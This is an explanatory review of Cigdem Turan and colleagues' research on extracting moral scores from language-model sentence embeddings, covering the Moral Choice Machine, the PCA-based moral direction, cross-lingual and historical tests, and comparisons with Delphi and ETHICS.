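# Reception and criticism of Cigdem Turan's work on moral directions in language models

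## What Turan and her co-authors built and what they reported

Cigdem Turan is a computer scientist who, at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany, studied whether language models pick up moral attitudes from the text they learn from. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing, such as which words tend to appear together and which word is likely to fill a gap. By 2017, researchers knew that such programs pick up prejudices from text and link certain jobs with men and others with women. In papers from 2019 to 2022, Turan and her colleagues argued that the programs also acquire a record of what people approve and disapprove of, and that a fairly simple calculation can extract it.

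That is a descriptive claim about what people approve of, not a normative claim about what is actually right. The Darmstadt papers make the descriptive claim, although some of their titles sound normative. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### Who did what

The work was collective, and others started it. Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kristian Kersting introduced the first method in *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019). Turan had come to Darmstadt in 2018, after a doctorate at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Her staff page, *Dr. Cigdem Turan*, gives facial behaviour analysis as her main interest and lists a minor in social psychology.

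In December 2019, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues released an early version of the second method in *BERT has a Moral Compass*. In May 2020, Schramowski, Turan, Jentzsch and colleagues published a journal article, *The Moral Choice Machine*, which extended the first method from single verbs to phrases. According to its contribution statement, Turan and Schramowski organised the text collections and retrained the models on them, and they ran the experiments and wrote the first draft with Jentzsch. The four authors other than Turan conceived and designed the work.

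Turan had a larger part in the paper that most later critics discuss, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in its final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. She and Schramowski contributed equally to it. Turan helped to design the overall research, designed the user studies with Nico Andersen, and ran and analysed them herself. Schramowski did the text generation experiments. He and Turan are the corresponding authors of both the 2020 and the 2022 papers.

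### Sentences as points in space

Both methods depend on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences as points in space, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The program that produces these lists, the encoder, learns where to place sentences from how people use words. In *The moral machine*, Fitzgeorge-Balfour's (2020) report on the work for the journal's publisher, Turan compared this to a world map on which "kill" and "murder" would be neighbouring cities and "love" a city far away. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which the team used at first, gives each sentence 512 dimensions instead of a map's two.

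Closeness here means cosine similarity, a measure from −1 to 1 of how nearly two embeddings point the same way. For two embeddings *a* and *q* the formula is

cos(*a*, *q*) = (*a* · *q*) / (|*a*| |*q*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows that point in opposite directions score −1.

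### The Moral Choice Machine

The Moral Choice Machine scores an action by whether a question about it lies closer to a "yes" or a "no" answer. The user picks an action, such as *murder people*, and inserts it into a template, a fixed sentence frame such as "Should I …?". The encoder then embeds the question and the two answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score for that template is

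cos(yes answer, question) − cos(no answer, question)

A positive result means the question lies closer to the "yes" answer than to the "no". The procedure repeats this for ten templates and averages the results into one moral score. Three templates use "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I", and the rest ask whether the action is okay, allowed, recommended, desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary. These are different questions, since an action can be permitted but impolite. The authors averaged over them because the better answer can change with the phrasing.

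An invented example shows the arithmetic, using embeddings of only two numbers. Suppose the embedding of "Should I lie?" is (3, 4), that of "Yes, you should" is (1, 0) and that of "No, you should not" is (0, 1). The question's embedding has length 5 and each answer's has length 1, so the question's cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 to the yes answer and 4/5 = 0.8 to the no answer. The score for this template is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the scores for the other nine templates add up to −0.8, the total is −1.0 and the moral score of lying is the average, −0.1.

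Jentzsch and colleagues ran a hundred verbs through the machine, fifty "Dos" and fifty "Don'ts". *Smile* scored 0.348 and *murder* −0.515. The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, so the two groups separate clearly, but the border between them lies below zero. (The scores in the December 2019 preprint are mostly about a tenth of these. The likeliest reason is that the first paper printed the sum over the ten templates and the preprint the average.)

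The team checked the scores against a simpler measure of how much closer each verb lies to pleasant words, such as *peace*, than to unpleasant ones, such as *war*. They reported a Pearson's *r* of 0.73, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how nearly two sets of scores follow a straight line. Schramowski and colleagues raised this to 0.88 with a newer encoder. These figures are high, but both are correlations between two statistics drawn from text, with no human judgments involved yet, and the team had already used the simpler measure to pick the hundred verbs.

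The results for phrases were more mixed. In the 2020 article *The Moral Choice Machine*, killing time scored highest among the killing phrases, followed by killing a killer, killing mosquitos and killing people. But torturing prisoners was among the 25 most positive phrases, and eating animal products scored lower than killing people. The authors also found that adding flattering adjectives could turn a negative score positive. *Harm people* scored −0.058, but *harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people* scored 0.019, which counts as approval. The embedding covers the whole sentence, so pleasant words raise the score even when they describe the people being harmed.

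### The moral direction

The second method uses no answers, because Schramowski and colleagues wanted to score any phrase, and the Moral Choice Machine accepts only questions with a matching pair of replies. They took their idea from Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 had used pairs of gendered words to find a single line through an embedding space that captured gender. Right and wrong actions do not come in neat pairs, so Schramowski's team used a list of good, bad and neutral verbs and looked for the line along which the verbs differ most.

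The tool for that is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In a long, thin cloud of points, the first principal component runs along the cloud's length, the second runs at right angles to the first along the next widest spread, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, which is the average squared distance of the points from their centre.

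The procedure starts from 54 verbs according to the paper's text, although the supplement lists 64. That list opens with two dozen friendly verbs, from *smile* to *care*, continues with two dozen harmful ones, from *harm* to *traumatize*, and ends with a mixed group that includes *eat*, *travel*, *steal* and *divorce*. The team put each verb into the ten question templates, without the answers, and embedded the questions with Sentence-BERT. This is a version of Google's language model BERT that produces one embedding for a whole sentence. They averaged the ten embeddings of each verb into a single point and applied PCA to the points. The first principal component, written *m*, is the moral direction. Any new phrase with embedding *u* then gets the score

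score(*u*, *m*) = *u* · *m*

This is a projection, which measures how far along the line the phrase lies. To bring the scores between −1 and 1, the authors divided each by the largest absolute score, that of *kill people*. With invented numbers again, if *m* is (0.6, 0.8) and a phrase is at (−5, −5), its raw score is −3 − 4 = −7. If *kill people* has a raw score of −10, the phrase's final score is −0.7.

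PCA receives no labels, so it cannot identify which end of the line is good. In the 2019 preprint the approved actions happened to fall on the negative side, with *welcome* at −7.9, and in the later paper they are positive. The authors named the line the "moral direction" after looking at what lay along it, so the name is an interpretation. The choice of verbs affects the result, and because the list consisted largely of very kind and very cruel verbs, it would be surprising if the widest spread ran in another direction.

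With Sentence-BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance. With the older Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% and the second 7.86%, and the authors found no clear single direction. They took this difference as a sign that better language models have better moral directions, but two encoders are limited evidence for that claim.

The authors call the first component's 25.64% share "the majority of variance". It is the largest share but not a majority, since almost three quarters of the variation lies along other directions. It is still well above an even spread, which would give each direction less than 2%, because some sixty points can spread over at most about sixty directions. The authors concede that the figure looks low but defend the direction as useful. They report that scores along the first component correlate with people's judgements, while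 scores along the second and third do not (*r* = 0.03 and −0.01).

### What people answered

Turan ran two studies to collect those judgements, using the same 117 yes-or-no questions in both. Some questions used a bare verb ("Should I kill?") and most added context ("Should I kill time?"). In the first study, 29 volunteers aged 18 to 35 answered in a controlled setting in Darmstadt. In the second, 282 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers excluded those who failed control questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout, which left 234 people from ten countries. About 60% of the participants came from Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and only five people came from Africa, although the authors call this study global.

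The Darmstadt study was designed to test whether context changes how people judge a verb. For each phrase, the researchers took the absolute difference between its share of yes answers and the bare verb's, then tested whether these differences were greater than zero. They were (*p* < 0.001), but absolute differences can't be negative, so the test was almost certain to give this result. The raw answers are better evidence that context matters. On a scale from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes), the Darmstadt group rated helping at 0.7 and helping a thief at −0.7.

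In the main result, BERT's moral scores correlated with people's answers across the questions at *r* = 0.78 in Darmstadt and *r* = 0.79 online. Squaring those figures gives about 0.6, so the model's scores account for roughly 60% of the variation in people's answers from one question to the next. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier match between two text statistics. One weakness is that nearly all the verbs in the questions were also in the list used to set the direction, although the context added to them was new to the method.

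A selection from the paper's own table of examples shows what a correlation of that size leaves room for.

| Action | Model's moral score | Darmstadt participants | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
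| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The best example of the model's success is "killing time". Although the word *kill* has one of the lowest scores, the model places the idiom on the approved side, close to where people put it. The model is clearly wrong about helping old people, which it scores at 0.1, below killing time. Both groups of participants put the two in the opposite order. Eating meat is harder to judge because the participants disagreed. Half the answers in Darmstadt were yes, compared with about nine in ten online, and the model's score of −0.6 is far from both. On guns for self-defence, the model matches the Darmstadt group exactly but not the online one. These differences between the groups show that "human moral norms" are not a single target,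 even within this small sample.

The team also probed BERT more directly by having it fill the gap in sentences such as "Stealing money is a … behaviour". Apart from "common", which the authors set aside as too general, BERT's first choice was "criminal" for stealing, but also for apologising and for pursuing a career. The authors treated these completions as informal evidence, and they yield no score. The moral direction does give a score, and in the same paper the authors also applied it to scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark and to filtering toxic text.

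### What the authors claimed, and what they did not

The aim came out of the research on prejudice. Turan told Fitzgeorge-Balfour in 2020 that the question was whether a program that picks up prejudice from what people write could also learn "positive biases like human moral values", and so acquire "a human-like moral compass". Bias here means any systematic leaning, good or bad. She also described an application to history, which involved retraining the machine on news from different years. It rated marrying and becoming a good parent as extremely positive for 1987 and 1996–97, and somewhat less so for 2008–09.

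TU Darmstadt described the work with varying caution. Its project page *The Moral Choice Machine*, which lists Schramowski and Turan as contacts, says that nobody can yet debate a moral dilemma with the machine. Its press release *How to "detox" potentially offensive language from an AI*, about the 2022 paper, says that a language model "contains a moral world view" once it has trained on enough text.

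In their paper, Schramowski and colleagues adopt a descriptive definition of morality, close to deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and not by their consequences. They use "normative" to mean conforming to what a society expects, which differs from the philosophical sense. They state that they are not trying to teach AI systems right and wrong, or to show that the systems "understand" morality. The models reflect the norms of the people who wrote the training text, whom they describe as an unknown group. For BERT, which learned mainly from English-language books and Wikipedia, they suggest that these are the norms of 21st-century English-speaking cultures. They write that such models "should not be used to give actual advice".

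In the same passage, Turan and her co-authors add that, based on their results, the task of building human values into AI "may not be insurmountable in the long run".

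## Tests across languages, periods and wordings

### The choice of verbs

Schramowski and colleagues derived the moral direction from verbs that the earlier work had already sorted into positive and negative, plus neutral verbs from in between. Critics could call this circular, because such a list would probably produce a line from kind to cruel whether or not approval is a prominent feature of the embedding space as a whole.

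For a test in the supplement to their paper, the team drew 64 verbs at random from the thousand most common in English, put them into the same kind of question, computed a new direction and compared its scores with people's answers. They did this three times. The verbs they had chosen themselves gave a correlation of 0.78, and the random lists gave 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average for the random lists, against 25.64% for the chosen verbs.

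The authors present these figures as a reason for choosing the verbs by hand. The figures also weaken the charge of circularity, a point the authors could have stressed more. Nobody picked the first two random lists for their moral content, yet the direction of greatest variation among their verbs still roughly matched human approval. The third list failed even though it included *kill*, *hit* and *suffer*, so a few harsh verbs are not enough. Three draws are too few to tell how often a random list would work.

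The team also replaced their list with other Dos and Don'ts from the earlier work that shared no verbs with it. The new direction correlated with the old one at *r* = 0.92, so the choice of kind and cruel verbs matters little. Only the random lists test what happens without such verbs.

Turan and co-authors mainly reply that the moral direction generalises to phrases not used to derive it. This is somewhat persuasive, because the direction does not place *kill time* next to *kill*, as it would if it merely reproduced their own sorting of verbs.

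### The wording of the question

The Moral Choice Machine always needs a question template, and the answer it scores higher can change with the template's wording. The moral direction method needs templates only to define the direction. Schramowski and colleagues scored the phrases from the user study as the questions participants had read, as averages over all ten templates, and as raw actions with no question around them. The averages and the raw actions both correlated slightly more strongly with people's answers than the original questions did.

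Changes to the action itself harm the scores more. Both the 2020 article *The Moral Choice Machine* and the 2022 paper report trouble with negation. This is a serious weakness in a moral score because adding *not* reverses a sentence's recommendation.

### Five languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested the moral direction in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. Three of them (Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting) also co-wrote the 2022 paper with Turan, so the study is more an extension of that work than an independent replication.

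They machine-translated the verbs and the filled-in questions, corrected some by hand, and computed a direction for each language. Then they compared the scores with the answers from Turan's online study. They used models trained on a single language and multilingual ones, chiefly XLM-R, which was trained on web text in 100 languages.

They first made each sentence embedding by averaging the embeddings of the sentence's word pieces. When this mostly failed, they tuned the models on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with human labels for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correlations with people's answers changed a great deal.

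| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, plain average | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, plain average | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| One model per language, plain average | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, tuned on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One model per language, tuned on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

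This matters for the claim that the norms come from raw text. The Sentence-BERT model in the 2022 paper had the same kind of tuning, so its moral direction also came from a model trained on human labels. The labels do not concern right and wrong, and arguably they only make readable what the model had already learned. But learning to recognise contradictions also teaches a model to separate opposites such as *help* and *harm*, which may partly account for the direction from good to bad.

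The untuned results do not establish whether the moral direction comes from raw text or from tuning. Eleven of the fifteen are between −0.30 and 0.12, close to zero, but the Chinese model reaches 0.70 without any tuning, and multilingual BERT does nearly as well in English and Chinese, so raw text is sometimes enough. Separating the two explanations would require tuning a model not previously trained on text on the same sentence pairs and checking whether a moral direction appeared there too.

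The high scores after tuning also need careful interpretation, because every language is compared with the same human answers. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that the online study collected no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. It also had no participants from China. The 0.77 for Arabic therefore measures how well an Arabic score matches the views of people mostly in Brazil, India, Britain and North America. It is evidence that the method works in Arabic, but it provides little evidence about whether the model has picked up Arab norms.

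The languages also agree closely with one another, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between the single-language models. German and Chinese correlate more strongly with English inside XLM-R (0.95 and 0.94) than in separate models (0.89 and 0.91), which the authors read as possible interference from English. Agreement was even higher in an older version of XLM-R that had been trained to place translations close together. The authors think this training more or less erased cultural differences. The differences may also be small because Turan's phrases were not meant to bring out cultural disagreement.

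### Subtitles and a questionnaire

Hämmerl and colleagues tested the method on ordinary sentences from film subtitles, paired with their translations, which should get similar scores. They compared English with German and with Czech, and for each combination of models they read the 500 pairs whose scores differed most.

Most of the large gaps were mistakes. XLM-R gave the German *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, against −0.69 for the English version, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. *Ich erwürg dich!* ("I'll strangle you!") got 0.90. Czech sentences containing the word for a crowbar or a murderer also scored very positive. In English, "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72, most likely because *like you* usually appears in friendly contexts. The German single-language model correctly scored both German sentences as negative, so multilingual training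 seems to have caused those errors. The researchers read only the worst cases, so their examples show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

Their last test used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into these five categories. The researchers scored its statements with the moral direction and compared the results with human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China.

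The researchers first had to rewrite the questionnaire. They removed "not" or "never" from two statements and "a lack of" from two more, then reversed the sign of those four scores by hand. Other statements still got scores with the wrong sign because they contained harsh words, such as those that condemn a bad act, so the researchers rephrased these too. They admit that this is a form of prompt engineering, which means adjusting the input until the output makes sense.

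Even with this help, no model matched the average human answers from any country, either in the scores or in the relative importance of the five concerns. The human data are not ideal, as they come largely from educated, left-leaning people at universities. In the three Western countries, political outlook also seemed to divide people more than nationality did. Still, the models differed from one another in ways that no known cultural difference explains. A correlation of 0.8 on short phrases evidently does not mean that a model matches people on more detailed measures of what they care about.

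### Norms by country

Two other groups compared language models with large international surveys. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) took questions from the World Values Survey and from the work of Geert Hofstede, who describes national cultures along six dimensions. They turned the questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and measured how much more probable a model made "important" than "unimportant". They did not use the moral direction. They tested three multilingual models in 13 languages, each of which stood for one country.

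The models gave different answers in different languages. On the World Values Survey questions, between 42% and 51% of the country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But these differences did not correlate significantly with those in either survey. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate one. But in the category closest to morality, "ethical values and norms", the three correlations were close to zero (0.04, −0.02 and 0.03). The models' answers also differed from one another, even between the two models trained on Wikipedia.

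Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used the moral direction with the same Sentence-BERT approach as Schramowski and colleagues, but added country names so that the model scored phrases such as "getting a divorce in [Country]". They also tested the English text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities each model gave to favourable and unfavourable endings. They compared the results with the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and a Pew Research Center survey (eight topics in 40 countries).

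The moral direction again reached 0.79 on Turan's phrases when no country was named. It and GPT-2 both did much worse on the norms of particular countries. The best result on the World Values Survey was 0.41, from GPT-3. GPT-3 reached 0.66 on the Pew survey, but its training data included text from the survey's website. It had probably not memorised the published scores, since the scores it gave were different. Part of the drop is due to the topics, since divorce, abortion and casual sex divide opinion both within and between countries, while hardly anyone defends killing people.

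Ramezani and Xu found one result more favourable to the moral direction. They compared how much countries disagree on each topic with how much a model's scores for that topic vary between countries. On the World Values Survey, the two correlated at 0.62 for Sentence-BERT, while GPT-3 showed no significant correlation. The moral direction therefore gives some indication of which topics are contested, even where it gets a country's position wrong. Neither model showed a significant correlation on the Pew survey.

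The models' scores fitted rich Western countries better than the rest. For the other countries, GPT-3 rated political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable than the people surveyed there did. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English texts about a country may often express an outsider's view of it. That would explain such errors even if actual norms did not differ.

They then trained GPT-2 further on the survey answers. Its correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that it had not seen, but only from 0.29 to 0.51 on entirely new topics. Its fit to the answers from Turan's study fell from 0.80 to about 0.7. So a model can learn national norms from survey answers, but it then matches English-speaking norms somewhat less closely than before.

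The problem persists in later models. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that the models it tested portrayed countries as rather liberal and as agreeing with each other more than they do in surveys. Multilingual models did no better than monolingual ones.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models directly, in six languages, whether an action was permissible. The models included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match. On a test with Chinese questions and Chinese judges, they did best in Russian and slightly better in English than in Chinese.

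A low score in Hindi could mean that the models apply foreign norms, that they are worse at Hindi, or that the Hindi speakers agreed less among themselves. Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that Qwen3.5-27B, one of the best models, gave for its answers. These were mainly about consequences in five of the six languages, while those in Hindi put more weight on duty. The judgements vary by language much more than the reasoning does, which fits the earlier finding that differences between languages are real but do not correspond to differences between peoples.

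None of this tests a moral direction inside a current model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether a direction extracted from English text also works for prompts in another language.

### Five centuries of text

If moral scores come from the training text, a model trained on older text should produce scores that reflect older moral views. *The Moral Choice Machine* explored this in 2020. Turan and Schramowski retrained the Universal Sentence Encoder separately on several text collections, and the team scored the same actions with each version.

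| Collection | Period | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1987 | 106,892 |
| Reuters news | 1996–97 | 11,693,568 |
| Reuters news | 2008–09 | 12,058,204 |
| British Library books | 1510–1600 | 1,443,643 |
| British Library books | 1700–1799 | 3,405,165 |
| British Library books | 1800–1899 | 230,618,836 |
| Four religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries | mixed | 167,737 |

Some judgements hardly changed, and killing people and stealing money were rated extremely negative everywhere. Others shifted in ways that sound plausible. In the news, approval of going to work and to school rose over the years, while approval of eating meat and animal products fell. Going to church ranked eleventh among all the actions in the religious and constitutional texts. Loving one's parents scored higher in those texts and in the books than in the news. All these sources favoured trust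 in friends, but only the religious and constitutional texts favoured trust in strangers. Approval of marriage rose and fell over the decades of the nineteenth century, but the ranking of possible partners stayed the same.

A shift in score can have causes other than a change in morals, although the paper refers to "the evolution of moral and ethical choices". Words change in meaning and in the other words they usually appear with. The collections also contain different kinds of writing, and news agencies, novelists and religious writers discuss parents for different reasons. The fairest comparison is between the Reuters news of 1996–97 and that of 2008–09, since the two collections share a source and are about the same size. Even so, the lower ranks of marriage and good parenthood in 2008–09 could reflect a change in what Reuters covered rather than in what people valued.

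Before the retraining, the encoder had learned from modern forums, news pages and Wikipedia, so a score for sixteenth-century books mixes old attitudes with recent ones in unknown proportions.

Turan and colleagues checked whether missing words could explain the shifts. They marked every action whose verb was absent from a collection, or whose verb and context never occurred within two consecutive sentences. Scores changed whether or not the words were present, so gaps in the vocabulary cannot account for all the shifts. But if a phrase's score changes after training on texts that never mention it, the change comes from elsewhere in the embedding space, and it is hard to treat it as evidence of what people of the period thought of that action. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

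Researchers could compare the news results from 1981 onward with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which began that year. No such answers exist for the sixteenth century.

### One line or several

All these tests assume that a single score can express a moral judgement. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) reject this assumption in *Morality is Non-Binary*, arguing that people weigh several values against each other and that the weights differ from person to person. In a debate on immigration, for instance, one person may put fairness to newcomers first and another loyalty to their own community. A score between "do" and "don't" records at most the outcome of that weighing, so it cannot represent what the two people disagree about. Hämmerl and colleagues concede that the single axis is a simplistic model of morality.

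Park and colleagues also asked whether the separate values are present in sentence embeddings to begin with. They used about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with the five moral foundations, each split into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. They compared an off-the-shelf model with two retrained versions, one trained on the tweets alone and the other on the labels as well. Training with the labels moved the embeddings of tweets with the same label closer together and those of tweets with different labels further apart.

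Only the version trained with labels produced visible clusters for the foundations. That was expected for the tweets it had trained on, so Park and colleagues also tried words from an independent dictionary of moral terms. They used a program to sort these words into between two and fifteen groups and looked for the number that separated them most cleanly. The best number was nine for the labelled version, close to the ten virtues and vices, and two for the off-the-shelf model. They connect the second result with the split between dos and don'ts that Schramowski and colleagues had found.

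The experiment partly supports the moral direction, even though it is part of an argument against it. The support is modest, since the two groups scored only 0.07 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, and the nine groups scored 0.15. The off-the-shelf model captured some of the differences between the foundations. When the program sorted the words into ten groups, 56% landed in a group where their own virtue or vice was the most common, compared with 71% after training with labels. The tweets are also all in English and mostly about American politics.

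Park and colleagues conclude that a model needs human labels to distinguish the moral values. This may hold only for sentence encoders of that generation, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models acquire separable directions for the moral foundations during pretraining.

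## Comparison with Delphi and ETHICS, and the dispute over describing and judging

Later papers mostly cite the Darmstadt work as evidence that language models absorb moral norms, and few criticise it. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) cite it for the finding that a moral direction agrees well with how people rate phrases. Ramezani and Xu adopted the method and reproduced its main correlation, then showed where it fails. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), rejects the whole project of computing moral judgments, but it criticises other work and does not mention the Darmstadt papers. In the press, the technology site Input reported on *The Moral Choice Machine* in 2020 and said it was naive to assume that robots will ever match thorough ethical decision-making.

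Talat and colleagues mainly criticize Delphi, a model that answers moral questions, but say many of their objections also apply to the ETHICS benchmark. Delphi and ETHICS differ from Turan's work in where the moral information comes from.

### Reading norms, teaching them and testing for them

Turan and her colleagues extract norms from an existing model. They choose the verbs that define the moral direction, but they do not train the model on anyone's moral judgments.

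The Allen Institute for AI did the opposite with Delphi, released in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing crowdsourced collections. They started from Unicorn, a version of Google's language model T5 that some of them had earlier trained to answer commonsense questions. A user types a situation, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short verdict. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

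ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, tests models on labelled scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd workers wrote scenarios and checked each other's labels. The researchers discarded scenarios on which the workers disagreed, so the benchmark covers only clear cases.

The Delphi team needed a huge number of labels, which came from mostly white, educated crowd workers in the United States, so they know roughly whose judgments the model learned. Turan and her colleagues needed no moral labels beyond a short list of verbs, but they cannot identify the people whose norms they measure.

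### The result on paired statements

Schramowski and colleagues tested the moral direction on the commonsense part of ETHICS without using the benchmark's training set. From the test set they extracted 966 pairs of similar statements, one acceptable and one not. In one pair, the narrator shoots a gun at a paper target in one statement and at a person the same distance away in the other. The team scored both statements in each pair and chose the higher-scoring one as acceptable. This was correct for 813 pairs (84.16%), compared with the half expected from guessing.

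This is good evidence that the direction works on whole sentences as well as short phrases. But choosing between two statements is easier than judging one alone. To label a single statement, the method needs a cut-off between good and bad, and the statement's score has to fall on the correct side. With a pair, only the order matters. If the embeddings of the two statements are *a* and *b*, the choice depends on

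score(*a*, *m*) − score(*b*, *m*) = (*a* − *b*) · *m*

The statements share most of their words, so much of what those words contribute cancels out when the scores are compared. Suppose hypothetically that the statement about the paper target scores −0.5 and the one about the person −0.8, because mentioning guns lowers both scores. Comparing them still gives the right answer, but with a cut-off at zero, both would be classified as wrong.

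If the scores of acceptable and unacceptable statements follow two bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair vary independently, an accuracy of 84% on pairs corresponds to about 76% on single statements, even with the best possible cut-off. Accuracy on single statements is lower still if the shared topic pushes both scores up or down together, as in the gun example.

The pairs are harder in one respect, since the method can't rely on the topic when both statements share it. It may still rely on harsh words. In one pair, the narrator hides either during a game of hide and seek or from a woman who is angry that he cheated on her, and a program that only counted unpleasant words could get that pair right.

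Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on ETHICS, after training it on 100 more examples from each part of ETHICS. They did the same with T5, the model Delphi is built on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the regular test sets.

| Part of ETHICS | What counts as one correct answer | T5 | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Four related statements, all right | 33.9 | 55.6 |
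| Duties | Four related statements, all right | 16.9 | 49.6 |
| Virtues | Five related statements, all right | 1.6 | 29.5 |
| Well-being | Two statements in the right order | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Commonsense morality | One statement, right label | 69.9 | 81.0 |

These numbers depend heavily on the scoring rule. Random guessing would put half of the well-being pairs in the right order, but would get all five virtue statements right only about 3% of the time. The scores of 84.16% for the moral direction and 81.0% for Delphi also do not show that the moral direction is better on commonsense morality, because Delphi had to label statements one at a time and some of its test scenarios were much longer. Delphi had an advantage too, because its original training data included short scenarios from this part of the benchmark.

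### Do models need moral teaching?

Jiang and colleagues list the Darmstadt papers among earlier studies that "characterize and model morality and ethics". They describe the 2022 paper as an example of work on a limited domain, in contrast to their own broad set of everyday situations. Their main result seems to count against Turan's claim. On situations not in its training data, Delphi's judgments matched people's 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no special moral training. They concluded that developers must teach models morality explicitly.

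Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, put this more mildly. They grant that ordinary training on text lets models "implicitly learn some moral sense", which is close to what Turan and her colleagues had argued, but they maintain that this is not enough to predict human judgment fully. GPT-4 reached 79.5% in their test. (It dates from 2023, so its score is no guide to current models.)

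Two other results in the 2025 paper suggest that the models had learned more than GPT-3's 60.2% implies. When the researchers put 30 examples into GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose to 82.8%, although the model had not changed. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than two thousand. These examples probably taught Delphi how to express what it had already picked up from text and from its earlier training on commonsense questions, since so few could hardly teach a model most of everyday morality from nothing. Training on the full set still added about six percentage points.

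In 2023, two AI ethicists published a critique of such systems that discusses the Moral Choice Machine. They contrast its creators' claim that language models mirror desirable moral norms with the Delphi team's conclusion that models do not convincingly acquire human values without special training. They agree with the Delphi team, but think the obstacles are partly matters of principle. The two conclusions conflict less than this contrast suggests, because a model can do well on one team's test and badly on the other's. Turan's team found that scores for 117 short phrases rose and fell with people's answers, while the Delphi team counted correct verdicts on much more varied situations.

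Their central objection is that moral judgment has no ground truth, meaning no independently established right answers to train on. A doctor can check an AI system's cancer diagnosis with another test, but no test establishes whether a moral judgment is correct. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgments count. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, had their crowd workers pass a qualification test and write what a typical person from the United States would think. The objection is strong against anyone who wants a model's moral judgments to be correct, but weaker against Turan's descriptive claim, because the scores can be checked against people's answers.

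The ethicists also argue that developers correct the biases they recognise, such as racism, but leave others, such as the prejudice against animals that pervades ordinary text. The Darmstadt scores don't fit this example well, since both methods rated eating animals surprisingly harshly. The harsh ratings may be errors rather than a bias in favour of animals, but they show that a model's biases need not match those of the society that produced its text.

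They argue that a model keeps the norms of the time when it was trained, and that wide use could then slow moral change. Turan used retraining on old books and newspapers to study this dependence on time. That dependence becomes a problem when a fixed score is still used years later to control what people read or write.

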